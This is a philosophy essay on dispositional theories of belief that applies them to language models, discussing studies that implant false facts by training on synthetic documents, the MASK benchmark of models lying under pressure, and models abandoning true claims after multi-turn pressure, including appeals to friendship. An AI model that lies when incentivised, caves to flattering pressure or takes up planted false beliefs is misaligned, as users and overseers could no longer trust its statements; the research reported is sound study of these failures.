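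Suppose Nora has lost the lottery and Ruth has won. They agree about the winning numbers, and their other beliefs differ mainly in that Ruth thinks these numbers are on her ticket. That one difference changes most of what they are disposed to do and feel. Ruth may not even be disposed to tell people the numbers if she wants to keep her win secret. Either woman might be surprised to see different numbers in the newspaper, but not if she thinks it often misprints them.

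### Do people share any beliefs?

Davidson thought that beliefs come only in large groups. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he argued that someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must have endless other beliefs, such as that a gun is a weapon and a fairly durable physical object, though he didn't think any particular list was required. He also thought that we can interpret people only if we assume they are mostly right and mostly rational, so he regarded holism as a fact about belief rather than a problem.

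Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore regarded holism about belief as a threat. In *Holism* (1992), they examined an argument that starts from the claim that some of a belief's connections to other beliefs are essential to it. If nobody can draw a principled line between the essential connections and the rest, it seems to follow that all are essential. Nora and Ruth would then not have the same belief about the numbers, because they connect it to different beliefs about their tickets. Nobody could change her mind about one thing without changing all her beliefs, and a psychological law about people who believe P might apply to only one person.

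Fodor avoided this problem by denying that a belief's content depends on its connections to other beliefs. A dispositionalist can't easily do the same. If a creature's only mental state were a belief about lottery numbers, it would have no desires to act on and no other premises to reason from, so it is hard to see what dispositions the belief could give it.

A dispositionalist could say instead that people who share a belief need only be in similar states, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore doubted that this helps. If two people's beliefs are similar because they share many other beliefs, the explanation assumes that people can share beliefs, which it was supposed to explain. The dispositionalist has a better answer, because she can compare what people would do and feel without first matching up their beliefs. But Nora and Ruth aren't similar in what they would do and feel either. They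 are similar only in what each would do in the other's position. Nora would phone her friends if she thought her ticket matched, and Ruth would throw hers away if she thought it didn't.

### Stereotypes with conditions

Schwitzgebel's stereotypes apply only when other things are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this qualification with Nancy Cartwright's point that respectable claims in physics often need it too. Ruth's elation would then be an excused departure from the usual pattern.

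Owens thinks the belief that there is beer in the fridge makes this approach look better than it is. Nearly everyone with that belief behaves in much the same way, whatever their age, sex or politics. But to predict how someone who believes that Jill is single will act when she comes to dinner, we first need to know who he is, how old they both are, and whether he is married. Without this information, the stereotype contains little more than a readiness to say that Jill is single and to be surprised to learn that she isn't.

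He also objects to treating unusual behavior as something to excuse. When a fragile vase lands on a cushion and comes to rest, nobody explains this by saying the vase is fragile. But when a miser tells his guest that he is out of beer and becomes anxious as the guest approaches the fridge, his belief that there is beer inside helps to explain both reactions, and they are evidence that he has the belief. Similarly, if a young man asks Jill to dinner and gets his hopes up when she returns his call, this suggests that he thinks she is single, although not everyone with that belief would act this way.

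Schwitzgebel suggested two repairs in correspondence with Owens. One is to build the conditions into the dispositions. The stereotype for the beer belief would then include a disposition to stand on one's head and sing "My Way" if one believed that doing so would win a million dollars for anyone with beer in the fridge. Owens replies that almost any behavior would then be in the stereotype under some condition, and that excuses would be unnecessary because the miser would fit the stereotype as well as the generous host. The other is to have smaller stereotypes for different kinds of people, such as those who would pursue Jill and those who would avoid her. Owens agrees that this is useful in practice but thinks it abandons the idea of one stereotype for each belief.

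The first repair is better than Owens allows. The squares a chess knight can move to depend on where it stands and which pieces are in the way, so two knights may have no available square in common even though they move by the same rule. Similarly, Nora and Ruth can share a belief if it affects what each is disposed to do as we would expect given her other beliefs and desires. Excuses become less important on this version, but that is a problem only for someone who wanted to keep them.

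### Describing the whole person

Owens proposes replacing stereotypes with dispositional profiles. A person's profile is the total set of her dispositions to act, think and feel, excluding merely physical ones such as the disposition to dissolve in acid. When we say that Ruth believes certain numbers won, we add to a description of her whole profile, relying on tacit assumptions about what else she believes and wants. On this view, no single mental state consists in having particular dispositions, although having all of one's mental states consists in having a certain profile.

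This concedes much of the objection. Owens gives up trying to say what believing P by itself consists in, and argues that dispositionalists never needed to say it. Like Dennett, he ascribes beliefs and desires as a system, but he counts feelings and private thoughts as well as behavior.

He can still explain how people share beliefs. He asks whether Ruth has the dispositions we would expect if she believed P along with everything else she believes and wants, and we can ask the same about Nora. The harder problem is that when one of a person's beliefs changes, the rest rarely stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a map, where moving a mountain farther north also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path from the mountain to an oasis. But someone who changes one sentence in a list of facts about the mountain leaves the others as they were, and has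 to work out which of them are now false.

### Changing one fact in a model

Researchers can try to rewrite one of a language model's beliefs and watch what happens to the others, which nobody can do with Nora's. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Peter Hase and colleagues proposed ways to detect and update a model's beliefs, and tested whether an update carried over to paraphrases and to statements the new belief implied. They concluded that the models of the time had the qualities of belief only to a limited extent.

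The most thorough recent test is in *Believe It or Not*, where Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared three methods. The first was to write the false fact into the model's instructions, using the most effective of twenty versions. The second was to edit the weights associated with a particular claim. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

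One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Models that had learned the false fact from instructions or documents generally used it in practical tasks like the smart oven, except when the fact was one of the absurd ones. Both methods also affected answers to more distant questions. For example, the false law of gravity influenced estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. The editing technique mostly failed, often changing one consequence of the fact but not the others.

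The two successful methods gave different results when the model was challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. This reduced agreement with the false fact greatly when it came from instructions, but only slightly when it came from documents. Debating another model for four turns had a similar effect. The instructed model relied on the fact but could set it aside, like the lawyer who assumes that her client is innocent. In a separate experiment, the researchers implanted six facts in a reasoning model by training it on documents. Up to about 1,200 word fragments of extra reasoning made no consistent difference.

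Document training worked less well for absurd facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. This resembles Ryle's skater, who says the ice will hold but won't go near the middle. Both of the model's reactions are written answers, though, and they differ because the model had to use the law in one task and criticize it in the other.

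These results suit a holist, partly because of how the researchers prepared the documents. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. They did this partly because a single claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, either the year would have a different length or something else would have to keep it the same. So they implanted a small system of beliefs rather than a single one, and some of the apparent spread may consist of consequences that the documents had already spelled out. That is less likely for the practical tasks, which looked very different from the documents. Slocum and colleagues also left out answers that the judge found ambiguous, so a high score doesn't mean that the model used the false fact every time it was relevant.

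### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Probabilities allow a more exact test of how a model's beliefs fit together. A credence is a degree of belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a model's credence in P from the probabilities it gives to possible replies when someone asks "Is it the case that P?":

credence in P = A / (A + D),

where A is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "yeah", and D is the total probability of replies that dissent. If A is 0.6 and D is 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the credence is 0.75.

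Suppose the same method gives the model a credence of 0.5 in not-P. The two credences add up to 1.25, though by the laws of probability they should add up to 1. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that anyone who breaks these laws could be more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. Accuracy here means a low Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Lowering both credences by 0.125 makes them add up to 1 and improves the score either way:

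| Credence in P | Credence in not-P | Score if P is true | Score if P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.8125 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.28125 | 0.78125 |

This gives the model a reason to be coherent only if accuracy is its aim. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only been pretrained aims instead to match its training text. Since that text is full of contradictions, such a model isn't irrational when it contradicts itself. Further training that rewards truthfulness can give the model's internal states the aim of truth, and then the norms of coherence apply. They still apply after engineers edit the model. If an edit gives the model a false belief about gravity, the model ought to be coherent afterwards, even though it didn't acquire the belief by reasoning.

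A dispositionalist can accept the argument about accuracy but should be wary of the definition of credence. That definition is a graded version of the one-line analysis, on which a person believes P if she would assert P when asked. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only "revealed belief" and wouldn't work for a model that lies. They also make belief depend on the purpose of the model's training, whereas Schwitzgebel's production-line robot has beliefs regardless of its history.

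Their account also makes incoherence hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be irrational or may have accurately learned contradictory text. In related work, they trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to follow how incoherent the text was. But when they updated the model's beliefs, the results fell far short of an ideal reasoner's conclusions.

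Newer studies find that models are only partly coherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks a rival is as likely as not to open near a bakery, and gives the bakery a 40 percent chance of success if one does and 80 percent if none does. It should then give the bakery a 60 percent chance overall. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, and persistent incoherence about an item was a sign that the model was wrong about it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates probabilities from models' internal activations and finds little exact coherence, but argues that approximate coherence is enough to make the theory useful. Davidson could agree, since he required believers to be only mostly rational.

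*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model's reports are incoherent, either its beliefs break the laws of probability or the questions failed to reveal its beliefs accurately. Each conversation may also involve a different believer, in which case disagreement between two conversations is no more irrational than disagreement between two people. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore tests coherence across separate conversations and, as a weaker requirement, within a single conversation. For a similar reason, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for a whole set of questions.

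### From answers to beliefs

The connections between mental states that cause trouble for dispositionalists can also support the claim that language models have minds. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, such as what the capital of France is. They hold that anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes them. They also hold that answering is an action, that actions require intentions and intentions require goals, and that something that chooses answers and pursues goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

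Davidson holds that such connections are part of the nature of belief. Cappelen and Dever claim only that one state is strong evidence of the next. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, although an innocent man could be in the same position. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility that something could behave like a thinker without having a mind gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT has a mind.

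A critic could deny that ChatGPT answers questions, saying that it only produces sentences that would be answers if a person gave them. Or she could grant that it answers questions but deny that it knows anything. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from dictionaries, and from animal tracks in the snow, though neither a dictionary nor snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that we constantly infer knowledge from answers, as when a teacher gives a test, and that a critic who refuses to do so only for models needs a reason. The comparison with a dictionary isn't enough, because a dictionary can't answer follow-up questions that its compilers never expected.

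The model that gave two verdicts on gravity provides a better reason. When a student uses a law to solve a series of problems, her teacher can usually infer that she will defend it if someone calls it false. That inference failed for the model. Cappelen and Dever warn against concluding from poor performance that a system has no mind, since children and adults also make bizarre mistakes. They are right, but the critic needs only the weaker conclusion that a model's answer is less reliable evidence of its other dispositions than a person's would be. Cappelen and Dever treat their links as evidence, so the reliability of each link for models is an empirical question that studies of implanted facts can help answer.

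The link from intentions to goals has another weakness. A chatbot that praises a user's bakery plan may have the goal of pleasing her, and if so, it is also doubtful that giving an answer shows that it knows the answer.

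## How close must the match be, and is vagueness a defect?

The model that used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, and then called the same law an error, had some of the dispositions that go with believing the law and lacked others. On Schwitzgebel's account, it believed the law only if its dispositions matched the stereotype for that belief closely enough, but he doesn't say how closely they must match.

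Critics can fairly ask for a threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary. If believing P required 70 percent of the dispositions, someone with 69 percent would not believe P, although they would act, think and feel almost the same as someone with 70 percent. It also isn't clear what 70 percent would mean, since nobody can list all the dispositions. But a theory without a threshold seems to leave open who believes what, which is the main thing we want to learn from a theory of belief.

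### Forgetting and self-deception

Schwitzgebel thinks that in many cases the theory should leave open whether the match is close enough for belief, because the facts don't settle it. He argues in *In Between* (2001) that people are often in a state in which it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe P or that they don't. He calls this in-between believing.

Forgetting is the simplest example. A student can instantly recall that her friend's name is Konstantin. Twenty years later she needs some effort to recall it, though she can still correct someone who gets it slightly wrong. After another twenty years she can no longer do that, but she might pick the name out of a list. There seems to be no particular day on which she stops believing that his name was Konstantin, but a theory with a precise threshold would imply that there was one.

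Self-deception produces a more puzzling mixture of dispositions. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, Geraldine's teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch, she criticizes a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely says that Adam has no such problem. But she feels afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and she sees through his denials. In some moods she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in others she would take it back. In Schwitzgebel's view, even if we knew everything Geraldine would do, think and feel, it would be wrong to insist on a simple yes or no about whether she believes that Adam smokes marijuana.

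### Why this isn't low confidence

Geraldine feels quite confident at lunch that Adam doesn't smoke and quite confident at two in the morning that he does. If someone offered her bets, at lunch she would give long odds that he doesn't smoke, and at night she would give long odds that he does. So she isn't just unsure. A degree of belief of perhaps 0.6 that he smokes would predict neither bet, even if it were her average, because a person who is 60 percent sure hedges whenever the subject comes up.

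We could say that her degree of belief changes from 0.05 at lunch to 0.95 at night, which describes those two occasions well enough. But Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is working on a client's account and not thinking about Adam. Either number would be misleading then, because she still has both sets of dispositions. A declining number doesn't describe forgetting well either, because someone who couldn't recall a name a moment ago may be completely sure of it when she sees it written down.

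Low confidence is only one way to fall short of a stereotype. A host who thinks there is probably beer in the fridge will tell his guest "let me check", and will be less surprised to find none than a host who is sure. Geraldine doesn't hedge, but she falls short in a different way.

### Two verdicts on Ellen

Schwitzgebel thinks the right standard depends on why someone is ascribing the belief, as with the child and the Pilgrims. We can test this with another of his cases, Ellen, who studied Spanish in high school and agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would give up the rule if she thought of such a word, but she usually doesn't.

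Suppose the organizer of a classroom debate wants someone to defend the rule, and the editor of a Spanish newsletter wants to know whether Ellen will make mistakes with grammatical gender. They know the same facts about Ellen, but the organizer says she believes the rule and the editor says she doesn't.

The weights below are invented to illustrate the disagreement, and Schwitzgebel himself assigns none to dispositions. Each observer divides ten points among five dispositions and counts Ellen as believing the rule if the dispositions she has total at least six points.

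| Disposition | Does Ellen have it? | Organizer's points | Editor's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when someone states the rule | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Defends the rule in an argument | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Takes an unfamiliar noun ending in "a" to be feminine | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Calls a male anarchist "la anarquista" | No | 1 | 3 |
| Objects when someone else writes "el anarquista" | No | 1 | 3 |
| Ellen's score | | 8 | 4 |

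The observers' purposes affect the weights but not the second column, so each observer can still be wrong about Ellen. If she refused to defend the rule, the organizer would be wrong about her, not just using unusual weights.

The cutoff is as arbitrary as the weights, since Ellen would pass under both sets of weights if it were three and fail under both if it were nine. The table treats each disposition as present or absent, although Ellen will defend the rule only until she thinks of an exception. It also makes no allowance for excuses. Ellen should not lose points if she noticed what she took to be a mistake in "el anarquista" and kept quiet out of politeness. The total doesn't show that Ellen departs from the rule only for one small group of words. A student who applied the rule at random might get the same score and need quite different teaching. To describe Ellen carefully, Schwitzgebel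 would set out her mixture of dispositions and stop there, because he thinks there is no further question about what she really believes.

His flexible standard works less well when people pass on what they hear. If the organizer tells the editor that Ellen believes the rule, the editor will expect mistakes that Ellen wouldn't make. It would be safer to say she accepts the rule but gets the exceptions right. The stakes are higher when people with conflicting purposes need a single verdict. Suppose Geraldine signed a form stating that to the best of her belief Adam didn't use drugs, and his school accuses her of lying. She and the school will want to weigh her dispositions differently, and whoever decides the case will have to choose a standard and defend it.

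### Half an extravert

Schwitzgebel thinks the vagueness of belief is as harmless as the vagueness of personality traits. Nobody has set a minimum number of parties that an extravert must enjoy, and setting one would not help. The word "extravert" quickly describes people who differ in many ways, and we can always add detail.

In *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), he raises a difficulty for this comparison that he says probably troubles him more than any other objection to his account. Someone who looks forward to parties on some days and hates the thought of them on others is simply an in-between extravert. But someone who acts as if Earth were the third planet from the sun on some days and the fourth on others seems to have made an error. If beliefs and traits are the same kind of thing, it is hard to see why being in between is irrational for beliefs but not for traits.

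Schwitzgebel gives two tentative answers. First, the difference between beliefs and traits is smaller than it looks. A woman who longed for parties only when the wall beside her was beige would also seem odd, and being moderately sure of something is a rational way to be in between believing it and not believing it. Second, stable beliefs help people keep track of their surroundings and get what they want, and someone whose dispositions are badly split loses this benefit. A reader added that split beliefs tend to be self-defeating. A man who carries an umbrella but wears a silk shirt that rain would ruin must have made one bad choice. Schwitzgebel agreed, but noted that traits can be self-defeating too. Someone who is outgoing on Wednesday might accept an invitation for Thursday, when she will be shy.

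Schwitzgebel's two answers explain why in-between believing is usually bad for the believer, but not why it seems mistaken rather than just inconvenient. Part of the reason may be that a belief, unlike a liking for parties, can be false. Schwitzgebel hadn't decided whether these answers were enough.

### Stored but out of reach

Schwitzgebel also uses in-between cases against representationalism. If believing P means having a record of P in memory, and a record is either there or not, a representationalist seems forced to say that Geraldine either believes that Adam smokes or doesn't. Schwitzgebel later called this the Problem of Indiscrete Belief.

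Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum replied in 2018 that a record can be in memory even when a person can't retrieve it. Konstantin's old friend may still have a record of his name that she can retrieve only with the help of a list. Access comes in degrees, so her belief can seem to fade even if the record remains. They also think people store beliefs in separate groups that may contradict each other. Geraldine might have a record that Adam smokes, which affects her feelings at night, and another that he doesn't, which she uses in conversation.

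On their view, such cases often seem to have no answer because the descriptions leave out too much, and experiments could tell us more. For example, people should take longer to work something out than to retrieve it from memory. Someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets, but has never considered whether there are fewer than 127, should be slower to agree to the second claim than to the first.

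Moore and Botterill extend this reply by sorting Schwitzgebel's cases into kinds. Forgetting a name is a failure of access. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but won't defend the idea in a debate, has two contradictory beliefs. Ben has read an email saying that a bridge on his commute is closed, but sets off toward it the next morning. Moore and Botterill suggest that he has a conscious belief that the bridge is closed, and that a habit or other unconscious state controls his driving. They explain racial bias similarly. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, treats people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal, but act as if they weren't, as in-between believers. Moore and Botterill object that if we say only that all these people partly match the stereotype for a belief, we neglect important differences between them.

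A dispositionalist can recognize these differences, because they are differences in what people would do and when. Konstantin's friend needs a hint, Ben needs a reminder, and Antonio changes his mind on his way from the church to the debate. Schwitzgebel's list of common departures from a stereotype has separate entries for partial forgetting, self-deception and failing to put two and two together. Representationalists add a hypothesis about what causes each pattern, which may be valuable but doesn't show that the pattern matters less to belief than its cause.

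Representationalism also doesn't remove the vagueness. Moore and Botterill say that having a representation of P should not be confused with what someone really believes "at the personal level", which they accept is sometimes vague. They point out that an albino tiger is still a tiger because of its underlying nature. On their view, stored records don't settle doubtful cases of belief in the same way, so finding the right record in Geraldine's brain would not prove that she believes Adam smokes. If they are right, representationalism can accommodate in-between cases, and vagueness is not a special defect of dispositionalism.

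Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that everyday talk of belief is messy, but argue that if psychology discovers facts about our beliefs that a superficial account can't explain, we should prefer a deeper account. Schwitzgebel partly agrees. In *Dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could identify the structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

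### Do most beliefs have a stereotype?

Moore and Botterill also argue that neither of Schwitzgebel's additions to Ryle's theory, dispositions to feel and stereotypes, can save it. They agree that beliefs affect how people feel. For example, a man who reaches for his wallet and finds it gone reacts strongly and immediately. But they think the feeling is an effect of his belief, not part of it. For a liberal dispositionalist, the belief consists partly in being disposed to have the feeling, not in the feeling itself. Moore and Botterill therefore need a further argument to show that the belief is a separate state that causes the feeling.

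Moore and Botterill's objection to stereotypes starts, like Owens's, from the fact that beliefs affect behavior only in combination with other mental states. Socrates, for example, believed that there was hemlock in his cup and drank from it. They distinguish three classes of belief. Some beliefs have customary effects, at least within one culture, such as taking an umbrella because it is raining. Others have effects that vary widely, as when the belief that it is 6:30 a.m. makes one person leap out of bed and another pull up the covers. Beliefs of the third class, such as that Napoleon died on St. Helena, have little to do with most people's desires, so a stereotype could include only that the believer will say so if she wants to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that the vast majority of beliefs have no stereotype, in which case a believer would have nothing to match.

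Someone who holds the belief about Napoleon will also infer that he died on an island, and will be puzzled by a film in which he dies at Waterloo. For the belief about the time, a dispositionalist can include the believer's other beliefs and desires in the conditions, as with the rule for moving a chess knight. Moore and Botterill think the resulting conditions would be hideously complicated, but people predict what others will do at 6:30 without writing them out.

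Beliefs can also move from one class to another. In another of Moore and Botterill's examples, a person who knows some geology believes that the rocks under her feet contain lithium, but the belief has no effect until industry urgently needs lithium for batteries. A dispositionalist can reply, as with Braithwaite's idle beliefs, that she had the disposition all along. But this reply brings back the worry about excuses, because a missing desire can explain away almost any mismatch with a stereotype.

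### A benchmark that needs a cutoff

A philosopher can leave the standard to judgment, but a program that scores language models needs a rule. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure how often models lie, as opposed to how often they are wrong, so they had to determine what each model believed.

They collected 1,500 examples in which a model has an incentive to say something false, for instance in a press statement. In most of them, they asked the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the question had only two possible answers, they added two indirect questions. They credited the model with a belief only if all these answers agreed, and counted it as lying if it contradicted that belief under pressure. They classified a model whose neutral answers disagreed as having "no belief", and did not count anything it said under pressure as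 a lie.

This rule is demanding. A model that answers yes 90 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, will give five matching answers only about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If four matching answers out of five were enough, the same model would pass about 92 percent of the time, with no change in its dispositions. Schwitzgebel would have no reason to say that a model has no belief on a question because it gives the same answer only four times out of five. Like Geraldine, it may be in between believing and not believing.

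A strict rule makes sense if the purpose is to accuse a model of lying, because the accusation requires good evidence that the model believed otherwise. But Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as the share of all cases in which the model doesn't lie, so a model can raise its score by giving inconsistent answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of cases and scored 73.4, while the smallest Llama model they tested lied in only 13.1 percent and scored 86.9. Yet Claude was explicitly honest in 47.6 percent of cases and the Llama model in 13.9 percent. In the remaining 73 percent, the Llama model evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

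Ren and colleagues were aware of this problem. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often, and that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores. The larger models might just have had more beliefs to lie about. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the relation between computing power and dishonesty weakened but remained. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but anyone designing a benchmark that compares statements with beliefs still has to decide what to do when a model contradicts itself.

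MASK also gives all the weight to what a model says when it isn't under pressure to give a particular answer. Geraldine sometimes tells her therapist something different from what she says over lunch, where the truth would embarrass her, but she isn't lying over lunch. To check that models were lying, Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases. This is some evidence of lying, but Geraldine might also take back what she said once the pressure was off. A liar, unlike Geraldine, still relies on the truth when he plans his deception. To distinguish lying from a case like hers, researchers would have to look at what else a model does while it is still under pressure.

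## Does a language model match the stereotype for any belief?

The MASK benchmark credited a model with a belief if its answers to a few neutral questions agreed. Schwitzgebel looks for a wider pattern. He suggests that a language model has the belief* that P, which is the behavioral side of belief with no claim about consciousness, if it meets roughly these five conditions:

1. It consistently says P, or something similar, when someone asks directly.
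2. It often says P, or things that fit P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P or claims not to know, and rarely denies what obviously follows from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* obviously imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly says Q or becomes readier to say Q later.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against P.

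The conditions describe the stereotype for believing P, but they leave out feelings and limit actions to writing. Words such as "rarely" and "fairly" are deliberately vague, as is Schwitzgebel's standard for belief itself. The third and fourth conditions refer to the model's other beliefs*, but he hopes that a Ramsey sentence could in principle define all such states together.

### Paris and cobalt

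Schwitzgebel's favorable example is that Paris is the capital of France. A model with this belief* says so when asked. If a user wants to tour France but avoid its capital, the model leaves Paris out of the route. If the user asks where Japan's ambassador to France works, it infers that the embassy is probably in Paris. It doesn't switch to Lyon even if the user insists. Schwitzgebel thinks models are very stable about common knowledge like this and draw the right inferences from it, which is probably enough for belief*.

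His unfavorable example is the proposition that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. On March 11, 2025, he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is in that position. It answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25, so the answer must be number 27, which it said was iron. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. The reply both denied and asserted P, which violated the first and third conditions. On other occasions the model simply got the answer right or wrong.

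A newer model may well name cobalt every time, but that alone would not show it has the belief*. It could recite the elements in order and count two places from manganese each time it is asked, like the person who works out 17 times 3 on hearing the question. The second condition is a better test. A model that has the belief* should also object, without being asked to count, when a student's notes put nickel directly after iron.

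Schwitzgebel also asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs. Sometimes it chose waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes it wouldn't choose unless he pressed it. He counts this as another failure. It shows that the model had no belief* on the matter, but many people have no settled view about waffles and eggs either. The cobalt reply is a more serious failure, because the model had the information it needed and contradicted itself while using it.

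He concluded that models did not generally meet the five conditions. They made things up too often, changed their answers, lost track of their earlier output and made confused inferences, and a user could easily get them to make a statement and then retract it. Companies have since replaced the models he tested.

### Twenty turns of pressure

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly newer models hold on to common knowledge. Schwitzgebel cites their work, under what seems to be an earlier title, "Do LLMs Have Beliefs?", as a possible exception to his verdict on Paris. They don't try to settle whether models have beliefs. They treat a model as committed to P if it endorses P, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. They then ask whether any of these commitments is a core belief, which is one that so much else depends on that a person usually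 keeps it even when she can't answer an argument against it. For example, someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible still believes that things move.

They chose five propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The one about Madrid is closest to Schwitzgebel's example, and they consider it the least central of the five. They began each conversation with a false claim, such as that Barcelona is the capital, which the model rejected. They then applied up to twenty turns of pressure, of four kinds:

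- Epistemic: the model only repeats patterns from its training text, so it doesn't really know anything.
- Relational: the model and the user are partners, so the model should trust the user.
- Concession exploitation: the model has already admitted that it isn't certain, so it must give up this claim too.
- Meta-argumentative: the user describes the model's style of arguing and accuses it of evasion.

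Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. They ran five fresh conversations for each model and proposition, and counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment.

All the October models abandoned every proposition, typically within three to eight turns. Appeals to friendship were enough to make some of them, including a Gemini model and DeepSeek Reasoner, agree that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In supplementary material to an earlier version of the study, Sokol and colleagues report that the strongest February models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, maintained all five propositions. GPT-5.2 offered to treat a flat Earth as a premise for discussion but would not assert it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 eventually refused to continue. GPT-5-mini, tested with the same prompts,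 abandoned all five. In the later version, the resistant models also abandoned the propositions after further philosophical challenges and criticism of how they argued.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions were not core beliefs for these models under the tested conditions. The models held out while they had rebuttals and gave way when they ran out. Those that gave way could have admitted that the argument was unanswerable and kept the belief anyway, as a reader of Zeno can, but none did. Sokol and colleagues don't claim that models have no core beliefs, and they didn't test people with the same conversations.

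### What giving way shows about belief*

Core belief is a higher standard than belief*, which requires only fair stability. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way if it did so in any of its five conversations. If the conversations were independent, a model that gave way in one conversation in ten would have about a 41 percent chance of failing. They don't report how often each model gave way, so a model could fail their test and still satisfy Schwitzgebel's fifth condition in most conversations. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* (2025) suggests a more forgiving standard, which allows some models to be more deferential than others as long as a model doesn't defer more often when it is more confident.

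Whether a model fails the fifth condition also depends on the kind of pressure. A model that changes its answer about Spain's capital to please a friend clearly fails, because friendship has nothing to do with where Spain's government sits. The philosophical challenges are harder to classify. One of the prompts falsely told the model that its training data was mostly bad. A traveler who learned that her only guidebook was full of errors would have reason to be less sure of everything she had read in it, even without evidence that a particular page was wrong. A model that suspends judgment about Madrid after this prompt may be responding to what it takes to be similar evidence, as people do when they revise their beliefs because someone lied to them.

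We also need to know what a model does after it gives way. Suppose it agrees that Barcelona is the capital, and the user then asks for the address of the Spanish parliament. If it gives the address in Madrid, it has changed little beyond what it says about the capital. Sokol and colleagues did not test this systematically. In one conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and went on to describe ships that recede without dipping below the horizon. This is some sign of a wider change, although a novelist could write the same description without believing it. Gemini 3 Pro declared evolution false but took it back when the user asked for a final, unqualified statement, so it seems to have kept many of its dispositions throughout.

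The complaint that users can easily talk models out of their answers is therefore out of date for the strongest models of early 2026, at least on elementary facts, but it still applies to smaller models. Rewording seems to be less of a problem for such facts. According to Sokol and colleagues, a 2024 study by Moore, Deshpande and Yang found that models were reasonably consistent on simple factual topics when the question was reworded or translated, and less consistent on controversial ones. Schwitzgebel's complaint about changing answers still applies to questions that a model has to reason about, because different passages of reasoning can lead it to different estimates. Models' probabilities are also still only partly consistent with one another, so tangled inference has become less blatant but hasn't disappeared.

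### Does a believer need experiences?

Belief* leaves out consciousness. On Schwitzgebel's full account, someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France is also disposed to feel surprised by a map that marks Lyon as the capital, and to feel assent when she thinks "Paris". A system without experiences has none of these dispositions, so on his account it is at best an in-between believer, though it might fully believe on a narrow dispositionalism.

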